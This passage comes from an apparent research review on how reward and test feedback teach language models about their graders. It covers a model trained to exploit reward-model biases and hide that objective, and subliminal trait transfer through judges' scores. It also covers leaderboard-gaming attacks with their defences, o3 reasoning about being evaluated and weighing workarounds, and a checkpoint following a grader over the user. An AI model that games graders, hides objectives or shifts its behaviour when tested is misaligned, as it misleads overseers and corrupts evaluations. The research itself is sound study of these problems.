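*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with the same documents and an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. It replaced the original training with direct preference optimisation on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and the model again exploited held-out biases. A model trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way, whereas in the original experiment imitation alone had raised the use of the held-out biases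 from 20 to 34 per cent. The stray demonstrations might explain part of the difference, but so might the change of model or training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features. One feature was active when the model added an irrelevant population figure or recommended a film nobody had asked about, and also when it read the documents describing such biases. The feature has no single clear meaning, because in the original Llama model it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. It is therefore weak evidence that the model has a general belief about what reward models favour, rather than a set of habits. A stronger test would suppress the feature and check whether the model stopped exploiting the held-out biases while keeping its other abilities.

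Asking a model what it believes about its graders is less reliable. After Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its objective, the share of probing questions that led it to mention the biases fell from about 40 per cent to 3 per cent. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

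An outsider who also has the original model can learn more without asking questions. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) fed ordinary web text to the replication and to the Llama model it started from, and recorded which next words the replication made more probable. The words that came up most often included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the biases), "atomic" and "AI". They pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases, even after the replication had been trained to hide them.

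With Spanish text, the method also turned up colour words, which belong to a bias that training had not directly rewarded. The trace may therefore come from the documents rather than feedback. Comparing the finished model with a copy saved just after training on the documents would show what the later training added.

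## How a judge's unrelated traits pass through its scores

Anyone who read the answers that won approval could have seen that training was rewarding flattery, encouragement to gamble and chocolate in recipes. But a judge's scores can also pass on a trait that has no visible connection with the text being scored. Researchers have shown this only with language models as judges, and it is not yet known whether human raters could pass on their traits in the same way.

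### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues discovered the underlying effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. One copy of a model, the teacher, is instructed to love owls in its system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation), and then writes lists of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to owls and train a second copy, the student, to imitate the lists. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although it never saw the prompt.

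Blank and colleagues found that the prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training a student to imitate those numbers shifts its activity in a similar direction, and in that model the same direction also produces a preference for owls. Undoing the shift in trained students removed more than half of the effect. Other models represent concepts differently, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between models.

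The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that it appeared with low-rank adaptation but disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the student's system prompt. In one test, students trained under a prompt that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of answers under that prompt, but only 1 per cent under one that called them Qwen. Demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

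### A judge that only chooses between number lists

The teacher in these experiments writes all of the training text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, gave the biased model a much smaller role. A student with no animal in its prompt wrote five continuations of each number sequence, and a second copy of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged them. The judge wrote nothing. Its score for a list c was

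score(c) = log P(c | prompt to love cats) − log P(c | neutral prompt)

A high score means the prompt to love cats would make the judge more likely to write that list itself. The list with the highest score became the chosen answer, and the list with the lowest became the rejected one. The student then trained on these pairs, and the most effective version used direct preference optimisation. Picking the best and worst of five lists has 20 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to 4.3 bits, more than the one bit per comparison that Magistrali and colleagues describe.

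They trained another student on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels transmit a preference for cats, swapping them should reduce the student's preference for cats, whereas a side effect of training on numbers should be the same for both students. The table shows the change in each student's preference for the judge's animal, in points, compared with a student whose judge had only the neutral prompt. The last column gives the result of ordinary subliminal learning, in which a teacher writes the lists.

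| Judge's animal | Judge's labels | Swapped labels | Gap between the two | Teacher's own lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | +6.5 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | +1.4 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | +4.6 |

The gap is the cleanest measure because the neutral judge ranked lists by their plain probability and so selected a different kind of pair. It is large for cats and lions and close to zero for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues report that a second round of training can strengthen the effect, depending on the method. When students only imitated the chosen lists, the gaps started small and grew, but with direct preference optimisation all three shrank.

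Most language-model judges read two answers and name the better one. Magistrali and colleagues tested this kind of judge by counting the questions on which the student trained on its choices favoured its animal more than the swapped student did. If the judge's liking had no effect, this would happen on about 50 per cent of questions. It happened on 0 per cent for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas, so any influence was away from the judge's animal. When the judge had acquired its liking by training on a teacher's lists and was also given the prompt, the figures were 84 per cent for lions and 62 per cent for pandas, but only 2 per cent for cats. The clear results therefore come from judges whose exact probabilities the researchers could read.

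### Scores in ordinary reinforcement learning

Subtracting the neutral score also makes the trait easier to pass on, because it removes most of what the scores of judges with different favourite animals have in common. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) kept the whole score, as ordinary training does. Its students were two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Each wrote lists of invented words, or of numbers such as 4.27, with eight lists to a group. A judge scored each list by the log-likelihood it assigned to that list, and group-relative policy optimisation turned the scores into advantages. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a favourite animal by a system prompt or by further training on 400 examples. A list that contained an animal's name got the lowest score in its group.

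Training on such lists also moves a student's animal preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but different judges, one favouring sloths, for example, and the other lemurs. They measured a preference margin B, the average log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" in 40 test sentences. Transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes:

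S = ½ × (change in B under the sloth judge − change in B under the lemur judge)

In one set of eight pairs, B fell by 0.59 on average under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. Both groups of students moved towards lemurs, but the sloth judge's students moved less, so S was +0.09.

Two students, two ways of giving the judge its animal, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations. Kim and Choi excluded two of them because more than half of the starting model's lists broke the format rules. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5 per cent false-discovery rate, meaning that no more than about one in 20 positive findings should be false. In all 17, the student moved in the judge's direction, and six of the 17 used only numbers. Because the combinations share models and test sentences, their results may not be independent. A stricter correction that allows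 for any such dependence left ten findings, even at a 10 per cent rate. In one of the 17, the student had at first written words such as "squishy" and "gooey", which hint at a slug, but the other results held up when that combination was excluded.

An eighteenth combination narrowly missed the 5 per cent threshold. Across all 18, S averaged 0.035, so the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed between paired students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035) ≈ 1.07. If one student gave both names equal probability, the other would favour its judge's animal by about 51.7 to 48.3. Shifts this small hardly showed in what the students wrote. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations and found a change towards the judge's animal in two. Both changes were smaller than one percentage point, and neither was significant after correction for the number of tests.

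### Removing the difference between the judges

To find out which part of the reward carried the trait, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list. They split the reward into the average of the two scores, c, and half the difference between them, s, and trained on

r = c + αs

Setting α to 1 gives the original reward, and setting it to 0 removes the difference between the judges. In the two combinations tested, setting α to 0 reduced S from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004. The students still moved about as far from their starting model and followed the format about as well. The shared part of the score therefore accounts for most of the training's effect, while the difference between the judges transmits the trait. Two students trained on the same reward should not differ on average, so this control mainly rules out other differences between the paired runs as the cause.

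In the same two combinations, Kim and Choi replaced each group's eight scores with their ranks, and transfer stayed about the same. An order of preference was therefore enough for transfer, and people can give one without being able to state a log-likelihood.

### From a score to an answer

Kim and Choi explain the effect with an approximation for the first training step:

ΔS ≈ η Σ d(c) k(c) = η × N × corr(d, k) × σ_d × σ_k

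Here η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the N = 256 lists in the step. For each list c, d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' advantages, and k(c) measures how much making the list more probable also raises the preference margin. The last two factors are the standard deviations of d and k. Suppose the sloth judge gives a list an advantage of 0.5 and the lemur judge gives it 0.3, so d is 0.1. If making the list more probable also makes the student favour sloths, k is positive and the list adds to the transfer, whereas a list that makes the student favour lemurs subtracts from it. The transfer therefore depends on the covariance of d and k. A trait has to get through four stages to reach an answer.

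Emission occurs when the animal in a judge's prompt affects the judge's scores more than a change of wording or random seed would. This happened in 45 of the 46 combinations. Judges scoring invented words favoured letters from their animal's name. Judges scoring numbers preferred larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but the preference was unrelated to the animal's real size.

Absorption is the correlation between d and k. It is high when the lists that a judge favours because of its animal also push the student towards that animal. Across the 35 combinations with enough data, absorption measured before training correlated with later transfer at 0.49. It is a rough guide to transfer, since the combination with the highest absorption showed no clear transfer.

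Transfer then has to build up over 80 steps, while the student's lists keep changing, and with them the correlation between d and k. In some combinations this correlation appeared only during training, and in others it reversed. The random seed accounted for between 96 and 98 per cent of the variation in S for a given pair of animals, so we can learn almost nothing from a single pair of runs.

The last stage is behaviour, which changes only if the shift reaches the words the student would use in an answer. One sloth combination had twice as much transfer as a warbler combination, but only the warbler students named their judge's animal more often. A direct answer starts with the capitalised singular, and the shift had reached "Warbler" but not "Sloth".

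### Rude and harsh judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with a polite, gentle or neutral judge. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi did 40 pairs of runs for each of 12 combinations and tested the students with questions about their own manner.

Six combinations showed transfer at the end of training, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. The largest effect came from a harsh judge scoring Qwen's invented words. In three combinations, all with Qwen, the answers implied by the student's probabilities moved towards rudeness or harshness at some point in training, by at most one percentage point. The questions were about how the student describes itself, so the results don't show whether it would treat a user more harshly.

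Absorption was useful here as an early warning. The three combinations with the weakest alignment showed no transfer at any point, and the other nine all at first shifted in the direction their alignment predicted. Kim and Choi suggest using this method before training to check a judge for a list of traits the developer would not want.

### Would human raters have the same effect?

The judges above started from the same weights as their students, which no human rater does, so Kim and Choi also tried judges from the other model family. Emission still occurred in 45 of the 46 combinations, but none showed transfer. Nor did any of 16 tests with larger judges, half of which came from the student's own family. These judges' animals affected their scores as much as before, but the scores favoured different lists, which did not push the student consistently towards the animal. Average transfer across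 the 46 combinations was 0.002 (95 per cent interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for the student's own model. An effect up to about a third as large as that is therefore still possible.

A person presumably has even less in common with the student's weights than another language model does. If cat lovers ranked lists of numbers, there is no reason to expect them to favour the lists that push a student towards preferring cats.

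Human preferences could reach the policy less directly, through a reward model that starts from the same weights. The closest evidence comes from judges that acquired their preference for an animal through training. That preference transferred in eight of 23 combinations. But it did not transfer in three combinations where the judge learned from comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one was preferred. Real comparison data is more like these comparisons, because a label only marks which of two answers the rater preferred.

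However, ordinary answers have meanings, and people and language models share many associations. Even in Kim and Choi's experiments, judges from different families all favoured letters from their animal's name, and among Qwen's invented-word combinations this shared cue went with slightly more transfer. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) give a stronger example in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They scored 740,000 preference pairs from a public dataset by how much a prompt to be extremely sycophantic increased a small model's preference for the chosen answer. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made both the small model and four unrelated models more sycophantic. Earlier work had found that pairs selected in this way look unrelated to the trait.

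That selection kept only about 3 per cent of the data, so it was far more extreme than the effect of a rater's ordinary leanings. But it shows that a trait can pass between unrelated models through judgments of meaningful text. Raters with similar politics might, for instance, favour a certain style in answers about cooking. If a model had learned from pretraining text that people with those politics write in that style, rewarding the style could shift its political answers too. Demographic traits would probably leave only a weak trace in the labels, since knowing a rater's group barely helps to predict their labels, and pooling labels across a team would cancel leanings that its members don't share.

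None of these experiments used human raters. A direct test would recruit two groups of people who differ in one attitude and have them rank the same answers on topics unrelated to it. The experimenter would then train paired student models on the two sets of rankings and compare the models' attitudes. Each of Kim and Choi's positive findings required at least 16 pairs of runs, but all the runs in such a test could reuse the same human labels.

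### Having a trait and knowing who has it

A student can acquire a liking for owls from its judge without learning that the judge likes owls. The student may have no internal representation of the judge at all. Kim and Choi measured the students' own preferences but did not test whether the students could tell what their judges preferred.

Training data can also reveal the teacher's trait to an outsider even when training on it barely affects the student. Number lists written under a prompt are, on average, more probable under that prompt than under any other. Hu and colleagues used this to search for the teacher's prompt. They optimised 128 vectors that take the place of a prompt to make the lists as probable as possible, then had the same model put those vectors into words. In their main test, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The method also worked on lists that had hardly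 changed the preferences of Llama students trained on them.

A student's new preference can be misleading evidence of what its teacher or judge prefers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines cases where a teacher's trait strengthens a different trait in the student. Kim and Choi replaced "You love" with "You hate" in the judges' prompts for six combinations, and in three of them the students still moved towards the animal their judge was told to hate. In those three, the scores passed on which animal the prompt mentioned, but not the attitude towards it.

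## What repeated test scores reveal about a hidden test

When developers choose checkpoints or recipes by their test scores, the model comes to depend on questions it never trained on. This dependence can grow if a team keeps each change that raises the score and builds on it, even if nobody has read the questions. After hundreds of such decisions, the model may suit those questions better than others of the same kind, in which case its score will overstate its ability. Statisticians use the term adaptive data analysis for work in which earlier results guide later choices.

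### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far scores alone can take a person who knows nothing about the subject. They studied Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants predict the labels of a set of test items. During the competition, a public leaderboard shows their scores on some of the items, and Kaggle keeps the rest for the final ranking. If every label is a yes or a no, the attack goes like this:

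1. Fill in k answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item, and submit them all.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50 per cent, which will be about half of them.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the sheets kept.
4. Submit these majority answers as the final sheet.

With n = 4,000 items on the public leaderboard, the sheets that survive step 2 score 50.6 per cent on average, just above chance. Their errors are independent, so a majority vote of 200 sheets is right more often than any one of them. By a normal approximation, the final sheet scores about 0.5 + 0.23√(k/n) when k is well below n.

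| Random sheets submitted | Final sheet, 4,000 public items | Final sheet, all other items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61.1% | 50% |

The false gain doubles with four times as many submissions and halves on a test four times as long. Keeping the best of 400 random sheets, instead of combining them, would give only about 52.3 per cent. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a probability of two-thirds, the gain from k submissions on a test of n items grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). The score on the other items stays at 50 per cent because the leaderboard scores contained no information about them.

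Rounding the scores gives little protection. The attack uses only whether each score is above 50 per cent, and it still works if the scores are off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For 4,000 items, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to stop the attack on any test with fewer than ten billion items.

### Recovering labels from a precise score

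A very precise score can reveal individual labels with certainty. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, attacked a competition scored by log-loss. Contestants give each possible class a probability for each example, and log-loss is the average of −log(probability given to the correct class). A contestant can choose the probabilities so that every combination of labels produces a different score.

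Whitehill's example has two items and three classes, A, B and C. The contestant gives the classes probabilities of e^−2, e^−1 and the remainder for item 1, and e^−8, e^−4 and the remainder for item 2. These are the nine possible scores:

| | Item 2 is A | Item 2 is B | Item 2 is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| Item 1 is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| Item 1 is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

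A score of 3.00 therefore proves that item 1 is A and item 2 is B. If the leaderboard rounded scores to whole numbers, 1.01 and 0.51 would both appear as 1, and the contestant could not tell those two cases apart.

Contestants in the real competition had to assign each of 512 cervical scans to one of three classes. Whitehill recovered all 512 labels in 98 rounds, without training a classifier, and reached fourth place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard. Most rounds revealed six labels, which have 729 possible combinations. A seventh label would have raised that to 2,187, and Whitehill found no set of probabilities that kept so many scores far enough apart. The majority-vote attack is much slower. On a yes-or-no test with 512 items, 98 random sheets would raise the score from 50 to only about 60 per cent.

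Whitehill finished 225th because the organisers based the final results on a larger set of scans, including new ones that the leaderboard had never scored.

### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds most scores. If a new submission beats the contestant's best score so far by more than a set step η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old best score again. This weakens the majority-vote attack because each improvement makes the next one less likely. The number of random sheets that count as improvements grows only with the logarithm of k, so the attacker has few sheets to combine.

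The proof works by counting the possible histories of a competition. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can improve by a full step only about 1/η times. A list of when those improvements came and what the new scores were is enough to reconstruct everything the contestant learned, and it takes at most (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits. A short list means that the contestant could have arrived at only a limited number of submissions, and a large enough test measures all of them accurately at once. With a suitable η, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

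(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

and no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log k / n)^(1/2). On a test with 40,000 items, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the attack's false gain on an ordinary leaderboard from about 1.1 to 11 points. The same change raises the Ladder's bound by only 9 per cent.

The guarantee is loose for small tests. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of about 22 points. The Ladder did much better in practice. A version that sets its own step size stayed within the error that chance alone would produce, even under attack. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed, so honest contestants would have lost little.

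A contestant with several accounts gets a separate record of best scores for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that a test protected by the Ladder needs on the order of M/ε³ items, ignoring logarithms, to keep the error within ε against a contestant with M accounts. Protecting against ten accounts would therefore take about ten times as many items as protecting against one.

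### Why stability limits overfitting

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect the hidden test with noise. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, has both the training data and the hidden test, but the analyst can see only the training data. When the analyst asks how accurate a model is, Thresholdout measures its accuracy on both. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the hidden test accuracy plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

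The noise works because it makes the answers stable, meaning that no single test item can affect them much. Suppose that replacing one item with a fresh one from the same source changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, a guarantee that privacy researchers call differential privacy. The developer would then have been almost as likely to end up with the same model if that item had never been in the test. For such a model, the item is just another fresh question. The model's expected score on the item is therefore at most e^ε times its expected score on a fresh question. The same argument applies to every item, so

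expected test score ≤ e^ε × expected true score

If ε is 0.02 and the true score averages 50 per cent, the test score averages at most 51 per cent. No calculation the developer does with the answers can undo this guarantee. The values of ε for successive answers add up to a total for the whole process. Dwork and colleagues also prove that if this total is τ, the chance that the test overstates a model's accuracy by τ or more is at most 3e^(−τ²n), where n is the number of test items. When τ is four percentage points and n is 10,000, that chance is less than one in a million.

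For Thresholdout, they show that all m answers are within τ of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − β, if the number of hidden items is at least of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

This holds until the analyst has asked B questions about models whose training figure was wrong by more than τ/2. It depends only logarithmically on the total number of questions, so the analyst can ask an enormous number as long as few models overfit the training data.

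Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data in which 10,000 attributes had no relation to the labels. An analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most predictive, using a hidden set of 10,000 records to confirm each one, and then measured the resulting classifier on the same hidden set. Without Thresholdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63 per cent, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within the four-point threshold of the true figure. When 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee did not cover it.

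### Turning bits into percentage points

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, connect the false gain directly to mutual information. If a developer chooses which of several results to report, and each result is an average over n independent items, the average false gain is at most

σ √(2I / n)

Here I is the mutual information between the choice and the noise in the results, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and σ measures how much scores vary from item to item. For pass/fail items, σ is at most 0.5.

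Picking the best of 32 equally good checkpoints uses five bits. The bound on the false gain is then 11.6 percentage points for a test with 128 items and 2.1 points for one with 4,000. By the same formula, a false gain of 7.1 points on 4,000 items requires at least 58 bits about the test. The majority-vote attack achieves this gain with 400 sheets. Ten choices among 32 checkpoints carry at most 50 bits, so they could not produce that gain.

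The bound applies to the average error. A later version of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that, unlike the stability argument, it does not guarantee a small error with high probability. A procedure that leaked the whole test once in 1,000 runs could have a low average error but a very large error on that run.

### Kaggle and Chatbot Arena

Most contestants are trying to solve the problem, not deliberately attack the hidden test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were mostly competitions that had very small test sets or had not divided the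 test items at random.

Blum and Hardt had suggested why overfitting might be rare. People who use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Kaggle's contestants also had little to gain from an inflated public score, because the prize depended on items that weren't used to compute it. The result is less reassuring for developers who are rewarded for the public score, or for automated searches that can test thousands of recipes without a daily limit.

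Comparing two random halves of a test also misses some of what a developer can learn. A developer who discovers that the test favours long answers can raise the score on both halves equally. The two scores would show no gap, but the developer would have learned something true about the test, and possibly about a blind spot of the people who wrote it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where a high score brings publicity. Visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the votes into ratings. Some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers, some of whom work for the competing developer Cohere, submitted the same model twice. It received ratings of 1,052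 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance can explain the difference, but a developer who could choose would still publish the higher rating. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1,059 and 1,097.

The size of the typical gain is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6 per cent of votes against an equal opponent. LMArena adds that the effect fades as new votes come in.

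Russo and Zou's formula supports the lower figure if all the versions are equally good. With 50 versions and 3,000 independent votes on each against evenly matched opponents, picking the highest-rated one could inflate the win rate by at most 2.6 percentage points on average, or about 18 rating points. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the versions. The higher rating would then reflect voters' preferences, but the selection may have favoured whatever pleases Arena voters, including flattery or length. New votes on the chosen version would correct for luck but not for this effect of selection.

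Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' prompts, which provide information about the test separately from the ratings. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 per cent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

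Some tests check whether a model is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A developer could reward the model for passing such a test during training, or save the test until training ends and discard any model that fails. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that these two uses have very different results.

Suppose that one training method in ten produces an aligned model, and that the test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Now suppose that the developer trains on the test, and a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Training would probably make that change and leave the model's goals intact. Nearly every model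 would then pass, and a model that passes would have only about a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. MacDermott offers this last figure as an intuition, since nobody can be sure what path the training would take.

Training on the test gives a model far more information than testing it once it is finished. Training can supply hundreds of thousands of scores and adjust the weights after every batch. A verdict on a finished model carries at most one bit, and the developer discards the weights if they fail. If the developer works through a fixed list of methods and stops at the first pass, earlier failures do not affect how the next model turns out, so each misaligned model still has only a 10 per cent chance of passing.

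Repetition weakens the argument in two ways. More attempts give more misaligned models a chance to pass, and a long run of failures suggests that the whole list of methods is poor. For example, suppose that either 20 per cent of the methods work or none do, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. A model that passes at the first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, as before, but one that passes after ten failures has only a 19 per cent chance.

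Developers also rarely follow a fixed list of methods. They look at why a model failed and revise the method, so the test results begin to shape the models being tested. SparseValidate, a method from Dwork and colleagues for pass/fail checks, limits this influence by allowing only a set number of failures. Revision can then multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most the number of possible pass/fail histories, which is about 5,000 for 100 checks with no more than two failures. That is acceptable if the test would mislead one time in a million, but the bound is useless for a test that passes one misaligned model in ten. The guarantee also covers only errors that come from the choice of test items. If misaligned models pass because the test measures the wrong thing, fresh items of the same kind will not catch them.

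A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on the test can sometimes be the better choice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

Training on the test may push the last ratio down to 1, so that passing is no longer evidence of alignment. But if the same training, early on, raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would still do better than the 50 per cent that rejection achieves. Rejection is also expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18 per cent of models pass, so a developer would need about 5.6 complete training runs on average to get one that does. At $10 billion each, the reply's figure for a large future run, those runs would cost about $56 billion.

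## How models form beliefs about graders during training

The checkpoint that scores best on a hidden test may contain no belief that the test exists. Reward could teach a model something new about its grader, or it could only make the model act on information it already has. In the first case, for example, cautious answers keep scoring well until the model represents the grader's preference for caution, which it did not represent before. In the second, the model already has the information that graders favour caution from pretraining text, a prompt or a file, and reward makes it use that information more often. The answers would look the same in both cases, but only in the first would the model have learned something about the grader from the reward.

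### Facts that no training example states

Scores come without explanations, so a model that learned about its grader from rewards would have to infer facts that no single training example states. Language models can make this kind of inference from text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code number. The model could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about it. Other models, trained on the results of individual coin tosses, could tell whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex facts.

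Models can also describe habits they picked up in training. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices that never mentioned a taste for risk. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model trained to write insecure code could report that its code was insecure.

In both studies the models learned by imitating text, which gives far more information per example than a reward does. But reinforcement learning works roughly as if the model were imitating its own successful attempts. Together, those attempts could imply a rule about the grader, just as the distances implied Paris, though neither study tested this. To infer from its own caution that its graders like caution, a model also needs the premise that training strengthens whatever graders reward, which it can get from pretraining text.

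### Metagaming in the training of o3

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so researchers can check whether those thoughts mention graders. In the OpenAI article *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They examined a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training.

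Metagaming refers to reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. In one test, the instructions forbade the model to calculate with code. The model considered doing so anyway, reasoned that somebody could inspect its tool calls, and decided to obey. In another test, the model was given an impossible programming task and considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for the requirements.

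Metagaming became more common as training went on. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was facing an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stretch of training included no such tests. On ability tests, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning hardly changed in length.

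The incentives in a scenario also affected whether reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. In one test, it increased when the prompt stated that a score above a certain threshold would block the model's deployment, but not when a score below the threshold would block it.

Many of the model's beliefs were vague or wrong. It used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. One checkpoint, asked whether the question it was answering was part of a process by which developers oversee the model, reasoned at length and gave the wrong answer. The model also kept mentioning "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Across five tests, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised an evaluation but attributed it to Redwood Research. Schoen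 and Nitishinskaya caution that the o3 checkpoint may not have been naming the source of the test, since it seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

A reward cannot convey an organisation's name, so "Redwood" must have come from text. A footnote in the OpenAI article also suggests that reward acted mainly as an incentive here. Over the same stretch of training, the model reasoned more often about being tested, but its accuracy did not improve significantly when researchers showed it records of past work and asked whether they came from real use or a test.

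That comparison covers only one kind of knowledge, and the model may have learned other things about its graders, such as what they usually check. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but later appeared often, and they increasingly referred to something outside the scenario that was watching or scoring. But the model could have started using these words more without learning anything new about what its graders reward.

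Safety training had mixed effects. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of samples on the impossible programming task, but from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent on the record-keeping test, where the rate of misaligned actions also fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders, and we cannot tell which from its reasoning.

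### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model can also think about its grader and then ignore what it concludes. In a short article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research therefore measured how much a model's behaviour depends on beliefs about its grader, which they call reward-seeking. They distinguish this from reward hacking, which means getting reward by cheating. A model may skip difficult tests out of narrow habit without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well because it expects that to score well.

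In one example, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Prompts like this are an unreliable test, because a capable model may suspect a trap. GPT-5.5 treated one such conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a method that leaves the grader's preference out of the prompt:

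1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news stories, memos and textbooks, about a world in which the grader prefers one feature of an answer and another authority prefers the opposite. Train one copy of the model on them.
2. Reverse the two preferences and train a second copy on documents about that world.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each produces the feature.

The other authority could be the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law that served as a control. The features were programming style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. About 4,600 documents covered each preference. They described what an authority wanted but never how models behaved, so a model could not simply imitate the documents.

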